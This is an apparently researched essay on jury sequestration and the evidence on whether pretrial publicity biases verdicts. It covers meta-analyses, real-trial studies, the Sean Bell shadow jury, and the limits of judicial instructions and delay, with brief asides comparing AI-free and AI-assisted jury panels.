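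Dismissals during a trial can change a jury's membership again. At least six of the twelve jurors who acquitted Simpson had started as alternates. According to Famous Trials, the juror Ito dismissed over the newspaper note later said she would probably have voted guilty, and so did one of the two unused alternates. The verdict had to be unanimous, so one determined holdout could have prevented the acquittal. However, people who say this after a famous verdict may be wrong about how they would have voted in the jury room.

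Few people doubt that long sequestration is stressful. In *Court Security Includes Jurors*, the National Center for State Courts, which advises American courts, warns that even overnight sequestration disrupts jurors' lives and adds to their stress. The Simpson jurors' accounts fit that warning. Evidence that stress changes decisions is harder to find. Paul Rothstein, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Los Angeles Times that sequestration "breeds a kind of insanity", but he was giving an opinion about a trial that had just ended. A gruesome murder trial is also stressful for jurors who sleep at home, so a study of sequestration's effects would need to compare sequestered and unsequestered jurors who had heard similar evidence.

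Sequestered jurors who want to go home can do so sooner by agreeing on a verdict. Webber gave this as a main reason for releasing the Bronx jury, since jurors facing a weekend in a hotel with no chance to deliberate might rush to a verdict on Friday evening. The pressure would fall mostly on jurors in the minority, because a jury usually finishes fastest when they give in.

The New York study is the closest thing to a test of whether a hotel stay makes jurors hurry. If it does, juries that went home at night should have deliberated longer, but they did not take appreciably longer. That is some evidence against a large effect from a night or two in a hotel. But sequestration was compulsory in the more serious cases, which may need longer discussion, and this could have hidden a tendency to hurry. The study also has little bearing on jurors who have already spent eight months in a hotel.

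Sequestered jurors get to know each other well because they eat together every day and have nobody else to talk to. That might make them more willing to speak frankly, or create friendships and factions that carry over into the jury room. Tom Munsterman, who directed the National Center's jury research, thought it also gave the Simpson jurors an early idea of one another's views. The jurors said they had obeyed the order not to discuss the case. But Munsterman told the Los Angeles Times that a juror could come back from a day of testimony, raise her eyes and ask how many more days of it there would be. He believed that by October the jurors had in effect been deliberating for a long time.

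If he was right, the jurors spent longer than the four hours in the jury room forming a shared view, and they formed some of it without the open argument that deliberation is supposed to involve. This too is conjecture, since nobody recorded the jurors' evenings, but it suggests a problem with comparing an AI-free panel housed in a hotel with an AI-assisted panel whose members go home. The AI-free members would have spent far more time together, and a difference between the two panels' conclusions might come from that rather than from AI.

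Isolating jurors together can also encourage them to break rules as a group. Munsterman described a trial in which sequestered jurors resented their isolation so much that they built a television antenna from a coat hanger to watch forbidden programmes. Sequestration usually reduces the need to trust jurors, but in this case it gave them a reason to break the rules and companions willing to help.

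Sequestered jurors rely on their guards for meals, outings, telephone calls and news from home. One danger is poor supervision, as when Sheppard's bailiffs let jurors make calls that nobody properly monitored. Some critics have suggested another danger, that jurors may come to like the officers who look after them and then favour the prosecution because they associate those officers with the police. The Simpson jury gives that theory mixed support. Most of the jurors cared enough about three deputies to disrupt the trial with a protest when they lost them. Yet the jury acquitted a defendant whose lawyers had spent months attacking the Los Angeles police, so attachment to the guards clearly did not decide the verdict.

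### The decline of sequestration

Sequestration was already rare when the Simpson trial ended. Munsterman told the Los Angeles Times that he would be surprised if American courts sequestered even 100 juries a year, out of about 150,000 jury trials. Welty could not recall any sequestered jury in North Carolina. He found one 2008 survey that put the figure at 24% of all trials, but he suspected that it used an unusually broad definition. It might, for instance, have counted juries that court officers merely kept together during the day while they deliberated. There is no official national count, but the 24% figure is hard to reconcile with other reports from courts and lawyers.

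The Simpson trial made judges still more reluctant to sequester juries. Los Angeles County did not sequester another for at least the next sixteen years, according to a report that Welty cites from the 2011 trial of Michael Jackson's doctor. When Simpson was tried for armed robbery in Las Vegas in 2008, the Las Vegas Review-Journal reported that the court had no plans to sequester the jury. It also reported that an earlier local trial had cost $10,000 a day, partly because of sequestration. The National Center for State Courts advises judges to sequester juries only in the most serious cases and for as short a time as possible.

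Most judges now have discretion over sequestration, so they can weigh its benefits against its cost. *Impact of government budget cuts felt in Brooklyn Federal Court* (Miller, 2013) reports that prosecutors in a Brooklyn murder and racketeering case asked for a sequestered jury in 2013, and that the federal judge, Sterling Johnson, refused, citing "today's economic climate". He agreed only to keep the jurors' names secret, which would make them harder to find and threaten but would not stop them from reading about the case.

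Appeals courts rarely overturn a judge's refusal to sequester a jury. In the North Carolina cases that Welty summarises, the state's supreme court upheld these refusals because the defendants had only speculated that publicity would reach the jurors. In one of them, *State v. McLaughlin*, the court also noted that the jurors came from another county and that the judge had warned them often. A defendant who wants sequestration therefore needs evidence of a particular danger, which is difficult to get before the trial.

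A few jurisdictions have kept mandatory sequestration. As of 2016, Missouri still required it in first-degree murder cases where the state sought the death penalty, according to Pilarczyk. Canada requires it for every criminal jury during deliberations, as New York once did, though Canadian judges usually let jurors go home before deliberations begin, especially in long trials. Some members of a government committee wanted to review the Canadian rule because of its cost and the burden on jurors, according to the Department of Justice Canada's *Steering Committee on Justice Efficiencies and Access to the Justice System*.

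Partial sequestration, which isolates jurors only during deliberations, offers a compromise in prominent cases. It spares jurors weeks in a hotel but does not shield them from news at home during the trial. In Derek Chauvin's trial for the murder of George Floyd, the jurors were still going home each night when a police officer in a nearby suburb shot and killed Daunte Wright, a Black motorist, on 11 April 2021. Protests followed, and Chauvin's lawyer asked the judge, Peter Cahill, to sequester the jurors immediately and question them about what they had heard. Cahill refused, and sequestered them only when they began deliberating on 19 April. They convicted Chauvin the next day.

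Some judges still order full sequestration. In 2025 three former Memphis police officers went on trial in a Tennessee court over the death of Tyre Nichols, a motorist whom officers had beaten after a traffic stop. Because of the local publicity, the judge brought in jurors from the Chattanooga area, on the other side of the state, and sequestered them in Memphis. They acquitted the officers. The jurors lived so far away that they would have needed hotel rooms anyway, so sequestration mostly added the cost of guarding them.

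## The meta-analyses: how far pretrial publicity shifts verdicts

The Memphis judge who brought in jurors from the other side of Tennessee believed that local news coverage can change a verdict. Psychologists have tested that belief since the 1960s, mostly with mock juries of research participants who judge a simulated or recorded trial. In a typical experiment, some participants read news stories that make the defendant look guilty and the rest read neutral stories or none. Everyone then sees the same trial, and the researchers compare the verdicts.

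*Personal Beliefs and Public Print*, Locatelli's (2011) dissertation reviewing this research, describes an unusually realistic early example. In 1975 Padawer-Singer and Barton reported two experiments run with the help of New York's courts. They drew participants at random from the courts' jury pools and formed juries of twelve. Half the juries read a story saying that the defendant had a criminal record and had confessed. All the juries then listened to a recorded trial in a courtroom and deliberated. In the first experiment many juries could not agree, though jurors who had read the story were more likely to vote guilty. In the second, with more time to deliberate, juries that had read the story were more likely to convict.

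In 1996, however, Freedman and Burke published a study of people's reactions to a real case that had not yet come to trial. People who knew more about the case were more likely to think the defendant guilty, but the difference disappeared once they had read a summary of trial evidence, which the researchers had invented. A single study's result could be due to the particular case or to luck, so researchers have tried to combine the studies.

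### Averaging the experiments

A meta-analysis is a statistical summary of many studies of the same question. Researchers set rules for which studies count, then search for all that qualify. They try to include unpublished work, since journals tend to prefer studies that find an effect. They convert each result to a common scale. Here that scale is the effect size r, a correlation between exposure to publicity and verdict, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Then they average the results, usually giving more weight to larger studies. Finally, they look for moderators, which are features of the studies, such as the type of crime, associated with larger or smaller effects.

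Nancy Steblay and colleagues published the best-known meta-analysis of pretrial publicity in 1999. They combined 44 tests with a total of 5,755 participants, comparing people exposed to publicity against the defendant with people who had seen less of it or none. The exposed participants were more likely to judge the defendant guilty, with an average effect of r = .16. Psychologists still cite this work in court, for example in *Brief of Amici Curiae* (Bakhshay, Daftary-Kapur and colleagues, 2021), which was submitted to the U.S. Supreme Court.

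Locatelli later carried out a larger meta-analysis with two colleagues, including Fulero, who had also worked on Steblay's. They searched databases, journals and reference lists, and asked researchers for unpublished results. All 99 studies they included concerned publicity against the defendant. They analyzed opinions that participants gave before hearing any trial evidence separately from opinions given afterwards. The average effect was r = .323 before the evidence (37 effects) and r = .163 after it (68 effects). The second figure is almost the same as Steblay's, but this adds less support than two independent results would, because a later meta-analysis normally includes many of the studies in an earlier one.

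The drop from .323 to .163 suggests that hearing a trial removes about half of publicity's effect. The comparison is tentative because the two averages come from partly different sets of studies. It fits the courts' view that evidence can displace an early impression, but also implies that some of the impression usually survives.

Locatelli's average effect after trial evidence is fairly precise, with a 95% confidence interval from .118 to .207. But Locatelli estimated that the true effect in a single study could lie anywhere between −.222 and .550, depending on the case and how the researchers ran the study. A negative number means that hostile publicity made participants more lenient. A well-run experiment that finds no effect is therefore unsurprising and does not refute the average.

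When participants had seen the trial evidence, Locatelli found that publicity had larger effects in homicide cases than in cases involving sexual or non-violent offences. Effects were also larger when the evidence was of moderate strength, and smaller when researchers presented the trial more realistically. They did not differ significantly between students and other members of the public, although judges often object to research on students.

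Publicity can also favour the defendant. *The impact of pretrial publicity on perceptions of guilt*, a Purdue University master's thesis covering 98 effects, found that negative publicity was associated with stronger beliefs in guilt and positive publicity with weaker ones. In *Negative and Positive Pretrial Publicity Affect Juror Memory and Decision Making*, Ruva and McEvoy (2008) also found effects of similar size in both directions. In practice, defendants get little favourable publicity. Bakhshay and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 1,800 newspaper articles on 20 California death-penalty cases, in which 75% of the articles contained something negative about the suspect and only 19% contained a positive statement.

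The Purdue thesis also found that the effect depended on what researchers gave the comparison group to read. Comparing hostile stories with friendly ones produces a bigger gap than comparing them with neutral ones, because hostile and friendly stories push jurors in opposite directions. Only a comparison with neutral stories, or with none, shows how far hostile coverage moves a juror who would otherwise have known nothing. The effect also differed between published and unpublished studies, so an average taken only from journals could mislead.

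### From a correlation to a conviction rate

Conviction rates give a better sense of the size of a .16 correlation than the share of the variation in verdicts associated with exposure. That share, the square of the correlation, is less than 3%, which makes the correlation sound negligible.

Suppose 200 jurors judge the same case, 100 of them have seen the publicity, and half of the 200 vote to convict. When the groups are equal in size and the votes split evenly, r is the difference between the groups' conviction rates, so an r of .16 means a gap of 16 percentage points. Since the two rates must average 50%, 58% of the exposed jurors vote to convict and 42% of the others do.

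The gap narrows when most jurors agree. If the groups are still equal and p is the share of all jurors who convict, the gap is

r × 2√(p(1 − p)).

When p is 50%, the part after r equals 1 and the gap is the full 16 points. When p is 80%, it equals 0.8 and the gap is about 13 points, or 86% against 74%. When p is 95%, the gap is only 7 points. Translating an effect size into convictions therefore requires knowing how often jurors convict.

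These are rates for individual jurors, but a modest effect on jurors could become a large effect on verdicts. In a jury of twelve, 58% is about seven votes for conviction and 42% is about five. That difference matters because the side with a majority when deliberation began won over 90% of trials in Kalven and Zeisel's 1966 study of American juries, as Locatelli notes. If jurors make up their minds independently, the chance of starting with a majority for conviction is 61% for a jury whose members have all seen the publicity and 20% for one whose members have seen none of it.

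Experiments do not clearly confirm this arithmetic. The Purdue thesis found that the effect differed in size between juries and individual jurors, but Locatelli found no significant difference between studies with and without deliberation. Results for whole juries can also be lopsided. The University of South Florida describes a study of 96 mock juries in which those that had read only stories favouring the defence always acquitted, while those that had read only stories against the defendant convicted just 38% of the time.

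### Why close cases are the most vulnerable

Kalven and Zeisel also suggested that outside influences should matter most when the evidence is evenly balanced. Under their liberation hypothesis, jurors follow the evidence when it clearly favors one side, but balanced evidence leaves them free to follow their sentiments or other things they are legally supposed to ignore.

Publicity could have its largest effect in close cases even if jurors reasoned the same way in every case, because close cases have more jurors who are near the line between convicting and acquitting. In the example above, publicity raised the chance that a juror would convict from 42% to 58%, which nearly doubles the odds of a guilty vote. The same proportional increase in odds would raise the share of jurors who would convict only from 95% to about 97% in a strong case, and from 5% to about 9% in a weak one.

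Publicity may also change how jurors understand unclear evidence. Bakhshay and colleagues describe experiments on predecisional distortion, in which people interpret each new piece of evidence as supporting the side they already think is ahead. For example, a witness who hesitates could be lying or nervous, and a juror who has read about a confession may choose the explanation that fits the confession.

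Dennis Devine and colleagues (2009) ran the best test outside the laboratory, studying nearly 200 real criminal trials in Indiana. They surveyed judges and lawyers about the strength of the evidence, and jurors about what they had decided. They counted a case as publicised if the judge reported significant pretrial publicity or had removed jurors because of media exposure. Convictions were more likely when the judge reported substantial publicity, when the charge was more serious, and when the case was more complex, according to Temple University's *The Liberating Properties of Weaker Evidence*, which summarises the results for trial lawyers.

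According to Locatelli, Devine and colleagues still found a link between publicity and verdicts after controlling for the strength of the evidence. When they sorted the trials into weak, moderate and strong cases, publicity had a significant effect only in the moderate ones, as the liberation hypothesis predicts.

That result has two weaknesses. Sorting 200 trials into three groups leaves few in each, and a real effect can go undetected in a small group. Also, nobody assigned publicity at random. Newspapers choose which crimes to cover, and those crimes may differ from others in ways that also make jurors more likely to convict, such as how much the victim suffered.

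Not every test supports the hypothesis. *The Impacts of Evidence and Extralegal Factors in Jurors' Decisions*, which draws on 38 sexual assault trials in Indianapolis, describes earlier attempts to test it as mixed and unpersuasive. In 1999 Kerr, Niedermeier and Kaplan gave mock jurors either a weak or a moderately strong case, with publicity for or against the defendant. Publicity mattered, but no more in the moderate case than in the weak one. Still, the Indiana trials and Locatelli's meta-analysis both support the hypothesis using very different methods, and the arithmetic gives a reason to expect it. An AI-free panel would probably resemble a jury in a close case, because organisers have little reason to convene one over a question with an obvious answer.

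### The argument that publicity hardly matters

Jon Bruschke and William Loges, two American communication researchers, have argued for years that psychologists exaggerate the effect. Their interest began with the Simpson trial, when many people blamed the media for the verdict. They decided to look at real cases, starting with Bruschke and Loges (1999), *Relationship between pretrial publicity and trial outcomes*, on federal murder trials. They searched a news database for stories about each case and compared the number of stories with the outcome. In WNYC Studios' *Jury Nullification*, a radio interview, Loges gave these figures for about 300 federal murder trials from 1993 to 1995:

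| Coverage of the case | Defendants convicted |
|---|---|
| None | 79% |
| Low (1 to 5 stories) | 92% |
| Moderate (up to 10 stories) | 68% |
| High (11 or more stories) | 81% |

Juries convicted about as often in the most heavily covered cases as in those with no coverage, and the rates in between follow no obvious pattern. Loges concluded that the amount of publicity is not directly related to the outcome. He also said that 70% of the trials had received no coverage. Locatelli puts that share at about 46% for the 1999 article, which may have covered a different set of cases. On either figure, publicity is not a problem in many murder trials.

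The two researchers did find longer sentences in cases with more coverage. Loges told Oregon State University that this might be because of the nature of the crimes or because judges didn't want to look soft on crime, and neither explanation involves the jury.

Bruschke thinks publicity has little effect on real jurors mainly because people forget it. In Cal State Fullerton's *The Jury's Still Out on the Effects of Pretrial Publicity*, he cites a 2002 study by Neil Vidmar in which people read three front-page stories that named a notorious drug dealer 17 times. Two weeks later, only one of the readers could recall the name. Real jurors have much longer to forget than participants in experiments, who have a few weeks at most. Bruschke told Cal State Fullerton that in the murder cases he and Loges studied, ten months to three years passed between the crime or arrest and the trial.

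He also expects the trial to outweigh the news coverage. Jurors spend days or weeks concentrating on testimony, and research on persuasion suggests that people who think hard about the arguments in front of them rely less on earlier impressions. He suggests that the Simpson trial may be one of the best examples, but this is doubtful because the acquittal does not show that jurors ignored the coverage. Locatelli describes a 1997 study by Brown, Duane and Fraser in which people who had seen more of Simpson in the media were more likely to think him innocent, because many had come to feel that they knew him.

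Bruschke's remaining complaint is that experimenters have designed their studies in ways that enlarge the effect. Some give participants only news stories before asking for a verdict, so participants have no evidence to weigh against the publicity. Others use a trial summary that takes minutes to read. Asking for opinions before the trial may also enlarge the effect. In experiments by Freedman, Martin and Mota (1998), hostile publicity raised ratings of guilt after the trial only among participants who had also given an opinion before it. Stating an opinion early may have committed them to it, and real jurors are not usually asked to rate guilt before a trial. Bruschke does not think any one of these flaws is serious, but he points out that they all push the estimate upwards.

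Real courts also combine safeguards such as voir dire and admonitions, whereas experimenters usually test one at a time. Bruschke and Loges (2004) proposed that safeguards which seem useless alone may work in combination. If so, an experiment could correctly measure publicity's effect on an unprotected juror and still overstate its effect in a courtroom.

Some judges share these doubts. When lawyers for Timothy McVeigh, who was charged with the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, asked for a change of venue, Judge Matsch trusted his own experience of trials over research based largely on simulated ones, according to Daftary-Kapur and Penrod (2014), in *Are Lab Studies on PTP Generalizable?*

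### How well the objections hold up

Several of these criticisms are accurate but prove less than they seem to. Bruschke is right that many studies find no effect. *The influence of heterogeneous exposure and pre-deliberation queries on pretrial publicity effects* (Bruschke, Gonis and colleagues, 2016) counts roughly equal numbers of studies that show an effect, no effect and mixed results. But a small effect produces the same kind of record when the studies are also small. Steblay's 44 tests averaged about 131 participants each. If the true effect were .16 in every test, slightly more than half of studies that size would be expected to miss it at the usual level of statistical significance.

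The federal murder trials have the same problem. If 70% of 300 trials had no coverage, only about 90 had any. Suppose a third of those, or 30 trials, fell into the high-coverage group. The two-point difference between that group and the trials without coverage would then have a margin of error of about 15 points. At a conviction rate near 80%, an r of .16 would produce a gap of about 13 points. So the figures are compatible with no effect or with one as large as that in the meta-analyses, but they make a much larger effect unlikely.

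Bruschke and Loges also counted stories without recording whether they were hostile, so a case with twelve neutral reports counted as high publicity and one with three reports of a confession counted as low. Heavily covered defendants may also differ in other ways. Bruschke says publicity can bring a defendant more resources, and a better lawyer could cancel out the harm from the coverage. Devine and colleagues relied on judges to say which cases had significant publicity, and they did find more convictions in those cases. A judge's opinion is also a rough measure, but it probably comes closer to identifying coverage that could have reached the jury.

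Locatelli tested Freedman's objection directly and found, across 68 effects, that it made no difference whether researchers had asked for an opinion before the trial. This is fairly strong evidence that early questions do not explain the average effect, though they may have mattered in Freedman's own experiments. The complaint about artificial trials has more support, since Locatelli found that the effect was smaller, though still present, in studies with more realistic trials.

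The effect of forgetting is harder to judge. Vidmar's readers forgot a name, but a juror hears the defendant's name again on the first day of the trial, and that may bring back the rest of the story. A person can also forget the details of a report and still have the impression that the defendant is dangerous. Ruva and McEvoy found that a delay made mock jurors more likely to mistake news reports they remembered for trial evidence (a source-monitoring error), but did not change their ratings of guilt. In *Trial by Tabloid* (2022), participants who had read publicity an average of nine days before the trial were still more likely to convict.

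Nine days is much shorter than two years, so these experiments do not answer Bruschke's point about real delays. Daftary-Kapur and Penrod came closest with a study that followed a real New York prosecution and found that publicity still had an effect 14 months after the crime.

Bruschke's position has become less absolute. In a 2016 experiment, he and his colleagues found that publicity favouring the defendant had an effect and hostile publicity did not, although jurors who had seen hostile stories convicted more often than those who had seen favourable ones. He now says that nobody can claim that publicity always matters or never does, and that social scientists have yet to work out when it does.

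### The likely size in a real trial

The best available estimate of the effect of hostile publicity on mock jurors who have heard the evidence is r = .16, which is a difference of 16 percentage points in guilty verdicts when jurors are evenly divided. The effect is almost certainly smaller in the average criminal trial, because many trials get no coverage, many are not close, real evidence takes longer to hear than an experimental summary, and jurors may have forgotten much of what they read.

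The estimate applies better to a murder trial in which the evidence is evenly balanced and jurors still remember hostile coverage. Locatelli found larger effects in homicide cases and cases of moderate strength, so the effect in a trial with both features could well exceed the average. Coverage of a confession is particularly dangerous. Locatelli describes several experiments in which such news, alone or together with a criminal record, made participants more likely to think the defendant guilty.

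An average effect cannot show that publicity changed the verdict in a particular trial. Kerr (1994) acknowledges this in the review *Effects of Pretrial Publicity on Jurors*, but still concludes that publicity can and does bias verdicts. If 58 of 100 jurors exposed to publicity convict, and 42 would have convicted without it, at least 42 of the 58 could have reached the same verdict anyway, and their votes do not distinguish them from the other 16.

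## The remedies experiment and the Sean Bell shadow jury: do instructions and delay work?

Moving a trial or sequestering the jury is expensive, so judges who accept that hostile publicity can shift a close verdict usually start with two cheaper remedies. They instruct jurors to disregard the publicity, or they postpone the trial. Psychologists have tested both remedies.

### An experiment on three remedies

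Kramer, Kerr and Carroll (1990) tested instructions, delay and deliberation together in *Pretrial publicity, judicial remedies, and jury bias*. Of their 631 participants, 617 were adults from the jury rolls, the lists from which courts call jurors, whereas many mock-jury studies rely on students.

The researchers used two kinds of publicity. Factual publicity contained incriminating information about the defendant. Emotional publicity contained no explicitly incriminating information but was likely to arouse negative feelings. For example, a report that police had found stolen goods in a suspect's car would be factual, and an interview with a victim's frightened child would be emotional.

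Participants saw the publicity and then watched a trial. For some, the researchers imitated a continuance by waiting several days between the two. They also tested an instruction to ignore the publicity. Before deliberating, participants gave a verdict, said how confident they were in it, estimated how likely the defendant was to be guilty and recommended a sentence.

The instruction did not reduce the effect of either kind of publicity, and deliberation made the bias stronger. The delay worked against factual publicity but not against emotional publicity.

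One plausible explanation is that people forget the details of a news story sooner than the feeling it gave them. A juror who was disgusted by a story may no longer remember what the police found, and so have nothing specific to hold against the defendant, but still feel the same disgust on seeing the defendant in court. If so, Bruschke's argument that real jurors have months or years to forget applies much better to factual publicity than to emotional publicity.

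The evidence for this pattern is thin. Kramer and colleagues described their support for delay as tentative, and their delay of a few days was short for a continuance. Daftary-Kapur and Penrod cite a 1986 experiment by Davis in which publicity had the same effect whether participants saw it a week before the trial or immediately before. Wilson and Bornstein (1998) wrote factual and emotional stories designed to be equally damaging, and found no significant difference between their effects. This shows that factual publicity can do as much harm as emotional publicity, but it doesn't contradict Kramer and colleagues, who contrasted the two after a delay.

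Delay also has practical limits. Much crime coverage is both factual and emotional, like the film of Wilbert Rideau confessing in jail, so a postponement might solve only part of the problem. Locatelli points out that the press may resume its coverage when the postponed trial begins. Kramer and colleagues thought that moving the trial, or bringing in jurors from elsewhere, was probably the most effective remedy and the most expensive. Their experiment did not test either option.

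### Following a real trial

Judge Matsch's objection to research based on simulated trials applies to this experiment too. In *Examining Pretrial Publicity in a Shadow Jury Paradigm* (2014), Daftary-Kapur, Penrod and colleagues tried to meet that objection with a shadow jury, a group of people who follow a real trial as it happens and give their own verdicts.

They chose the case of three New York police officers prosecuted over Sean Bell's death. On the night before Bell's wedding, undercover officers were watching a Queens nightclub for evidence of prostitution. As the club closed, one of them thought he heard a friend of Bell's say he was going to his car for a gun. The officer approached Bell's car with his gun drawn instead of waiting for the backup he had called. According to the defence, Bell and his friends saw an armed man coming and tried to drive away, and the car scraped the officer's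 leg. The police fired 50 shots, killing Bell and wounding his two friends.

The press had covered the case heavily and from both sides. The officers' lawyers asked for a change of venue because they thought the coverage had contaminated the jury pool, and the prosecutors replied by citing coverage that helped the officers. The officers eventually chose to be tried by a judge without a jury, and he acquitted them, so the participants' verdicts can't be compared with a real jury's.

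The researchers recruited people eligible for jury service through classified ads on Craigslist. About one in eight dropped out in each city, leaving 115 New Yorkers and 156 Bostonians. The New Yorkers had been free to follow the story since the shooting, about 14 months before the trial, and 85% knew of it. Only 5% of the Bostonians did, so the researchers could control what they read about it. Two weeks before the trial, they gave each Bostonian five or ten newspaper articles that favoured either the prosecution or the defence.

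Both groups then followed the case online in six sessions over ten weeks. Researchers attended the trial every day and prepared summaries that took about half an hour each. After every session, participants received New York's standard admonition to avoid coverage of the trial. They rated the officers' guilt on a nine-point scale as the case went on and gave verdicts at the end. The table shows the share who found the officers guilty on at least one count.

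| Participants | Leaned towards, or read articles for, the prosecution | Leaned towards, or read articles for, the defence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 72.4% | 40.6% | 31.8 points |
| Boston | 62.8% | 40.0% | 22.8 points |

The two sides had diverged by the end of the opening statements and stayed apart through the evidence, closing arguments and judge's instructions. People who had seen more coverage also tended to be more biased.

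### What the Sean Bell study can establish

The Boston results are easier to interpret because the researchers decided who read which articles, so the articles are the most likely cause of the 23-point gap. The gap lasted through ten weeks of testimony from a real case, far more evidence than most mock jurors hear.

The researchers classified the New Yorkers as biased towards the prosecution or the defence but did not assign their news coverage, so those biases may have had other causes. A New Yorker who already distrusted the police might have sought out critical stories and would have been inclined to convict anyway. Ken Broda-Bahm, a trial consultant who responded to Daftary-Kapur and Penrod, warned that sceptics could dismiss this half of the study as showing only that people who began the trial biased were still biased when it ended. Such pre-existing biases might also explain why the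 gap was wider in New York.

The researchers found no significant difference between the two cities and concluded that publicity works much the same way in an experiment as in ordinary life, but their samples were too small to settle this. Even if each group split evenly between the two sides, the nine-point difference between the gaps would have a margin of error of about 23 points. The effect in New York could have been much larger than in Boston, or somewhat smaller.

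These comparisons also lack a group that saw no coverage. The gaps therefore combine the effects of hostile and friendly stories and are not directly comparable to the 16 points from the meta-analyses.

The finding about delay also needs careful interpretation. Coverage began 14 months before the trial and continued, so a New Yorker could have read about the case again the week before the trial. The study shows that New Yorkers were still divided after 14 months with the usual news in between, not that one article can bias a reader for that long. This is a realistic test for a judge considering a continuance, since postponing a trial doesn't stop newspapers from writing about it. But nobody measured the New Yorkers' opinions just after the shooting, so their bias may have been shrinking all along.

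Daftary-Kapur and Penrod also conclude that the judge's instructions did not reduce the effect of publicity. The ratings show that a large bias remained after the instructions, but every participant received them, so nobody knows how biased the same people would have been without them. Broda-Bahm also wanted to know whether participants had promised to set aside what they had already read, which is different from promising to avoid new coverage.

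The sample was far from representative of either city. Participants were volunteers from a website, and 73% of the New Yorkers were women. The published description of the Boston group also contains an error, since it gives the number of white people as 187 in a sample of 156.

Despite these faults, the study makes it hard to argue that publicity affects verdicts only in artificial experiments. It used real articles and a real case that lasted for weeks, and people who read different articles still reached different verdicts.

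### Do instructions do anything?

The largest body of research on instructions concerns inadmissible evidence that jurors have already heard in court. For example, a witness might blurt out that the defendant has been in prison, and the judge then tells the jury to disregard it. Disregarding it resembles setting aside a news report, except that the instruction comes soon after the evidence instead of months later.

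*The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 175 tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and instructing jurors to ignore it did not eliminate the effect. Jurors seemed more likely to comply when the judge explained the ruling. When a lawyer objected to evidence and the judge allowed it, the dispute made jurors give the evidence more weight.

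Many psychologists and lawyers go further and say that such instructions are useless. The law professor David Sklansky disputes this in *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other* (2013). He points out that an instruction can reduce an effect without eliminating it. Some experiments compare jurors who heard the evidence and the instruction with jurors who heard neither. He likens this to testing a drug by comparing treated patients with people who were never ill. Such a comparison can show whether the drug is a complete cure, but not whether it helps.

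Sklansky listed 33 published experiments and found that instructions sometimes worked, sometimes failed and sometimes backfired. Some of the failures involved weak instructions. In one experiment about a bank robbery, the instruction allowed participants to use the defendant's earlier conviction to help decide who had committed the robbery. That was the question they had to answer, so they could follow the instruction fully and still hold the conviction against the defendant.

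He also found that later writers had misreported favourable results. In 1973 Cornish and Sealy published experiments at the London School of Economics in which news of an earlier, similar conviction made mock jurors more likely to convict. An instruction to disregard it removed the effect in both cases they tested, a rape and a theft. Other researchers have since described the instruction as working only in the rape case, only slightly or not at all.

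Only a few of the experiments on Sklansky's list concern publicity, and their results are more encouraging than those of Kramer and colleagues. In a 1966 study by Rita Simon, jurors followed an instruction to disregard publicity. The same year, Kline and Jess reported that three of four mock juries followed such an instruction, while the fourth used the news reports to reach its verdict. In 1998, Freedman and colleagues found that publicity did not raise convictions and that an admonition lowered them slightly.

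These results suggest that a clear instruction can reduce the influence of outside information in some cases, but they give little reason to think it reliably eliminates that influence. Sklansky considers partial success good enough for a trial if the remaining error is small compared with juries' other imperfections. The U.S. Supreme Court has decided that partial success is not good enough for some evidence. In *Jackson v. Denno* (1964), it refused to trust juries to ignore a confession later ruled inadmissible, and in *Bruton v. United States* (1968), it refused to trust them to use a confession against the defendant who made it but not against a co-defendant.

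Some courts have tried educating jurors instead of just instructing them. The federal court for the Western District of Washington made a video about implicit bias, meaning attitudes that affect people's judgments without their noticing. The nine-day experiment in *Trial by Tabloid* also tested this video. Some of the 330 undergraduate participants saw it before watching the trial, but it did not reduce the effect of the publicity. The video was about bias in general, and the researchers suggested that a remedy aimed at publicity might work better.

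More recent research on these videos has not found a benefit either. *White Participants' Perceptions of Implicit Bias Interventions in U.S. Courts* (Lawrence, Gittings and colleagues, 2025) describes the researchers' own earlier experiment, in which white mock jurors decided a civil case. A video had no effect on verdicts. Similar advice from a judge made participants more likely to find for a black plaintiff, but it did not weaken the link between their racial attitudes and their verdicts. The judge's advice may have made them less biased or just more anxious to look fair.

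### Why people find it hard to disregard information

An instruction to disregard a news report may not work if the report has already changed how a juror interprets the evidence. In *Positive and Negative Pretrial Publicity*, Ruva, Guenther and Yarbrough (2011) gave mock jurors articles for or against a defendant, or unrelated articles, and showed them a murder trial a week later. The publicity affected how angry the jurors felt, how credible they found the defendant, and how they interpreted the evidence as they heard it. These effects statistically explained part of the difference in guilt ratings between the groups.

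If publicity works this way, a juror who obeys the judge and relies only on the evidence may still be influenced by the article, because it led her to interpret that evidence in the prosecution's favour. Sklansky doubts that the problem is so severe, because jurors constantly revise their understanding of a case as new testimony comes in and could presumably discard one item in the same way. That is possible, but they would first have to notice which of their conclusions depended on that item.

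Jurors would also have to avoid source-monitoring errors. A juror might read in March that a neighbour heard shouting, and by October believe that a witness said so in court. An instruction to ignore the newspapers can't help, because she doesn't think she is using them.

In Ruva and McEvoy's experiment, delay made such errors more common without changing ratings of guilt, so the errors are probably not the main way publicity produces guilty verdicts. But they undermine the usual reasoning behind a continuance, because a juror may still remember information from a newspaper after forgetting its source.

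Trying to ignore information may make it harder to ignore, even for jurors who know exactly what to disregard. The psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed that suppressing a thought takes two mental processes. One is a deliberate effort to think about something else, and the other checks whether the unwanted thought has returned, which keeps it easy to recall. When people are tired or busy, the deliberate effort weakens first and the thought comes back more strongly. Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024), in *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, argue that jurors are especially vulnerable to this because they are also trying to follow complicated evidence and long legal instructions.

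Sklansky answers that judges ask jurors to disregard information, not to forget it. People can remember something and decide not to rely on it, and judges do this routinely when they apply rules about which facts count. This is a fair objection to the claim that instructions are bound to fail, but it is less reassuring when jurors have nobody to help them tell which of their impressions come from the forbidden information.

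Other jurors may be able to disregard information but not want to. Psychologists call people's tendency to resist restrictions on their freedom reactance, and here the restricted freedom is that of considering whatever seems relevant. In the University of Chicago's jury research of the 1950s, mock jurors judged a car accident in which the defendant was insured. Those whom the judge told to disregard the insurance awarded more money than those who heard about it without any objection. Suppression could also explain that result, since under both theories drawing attention to the forbidden fact would backfire.

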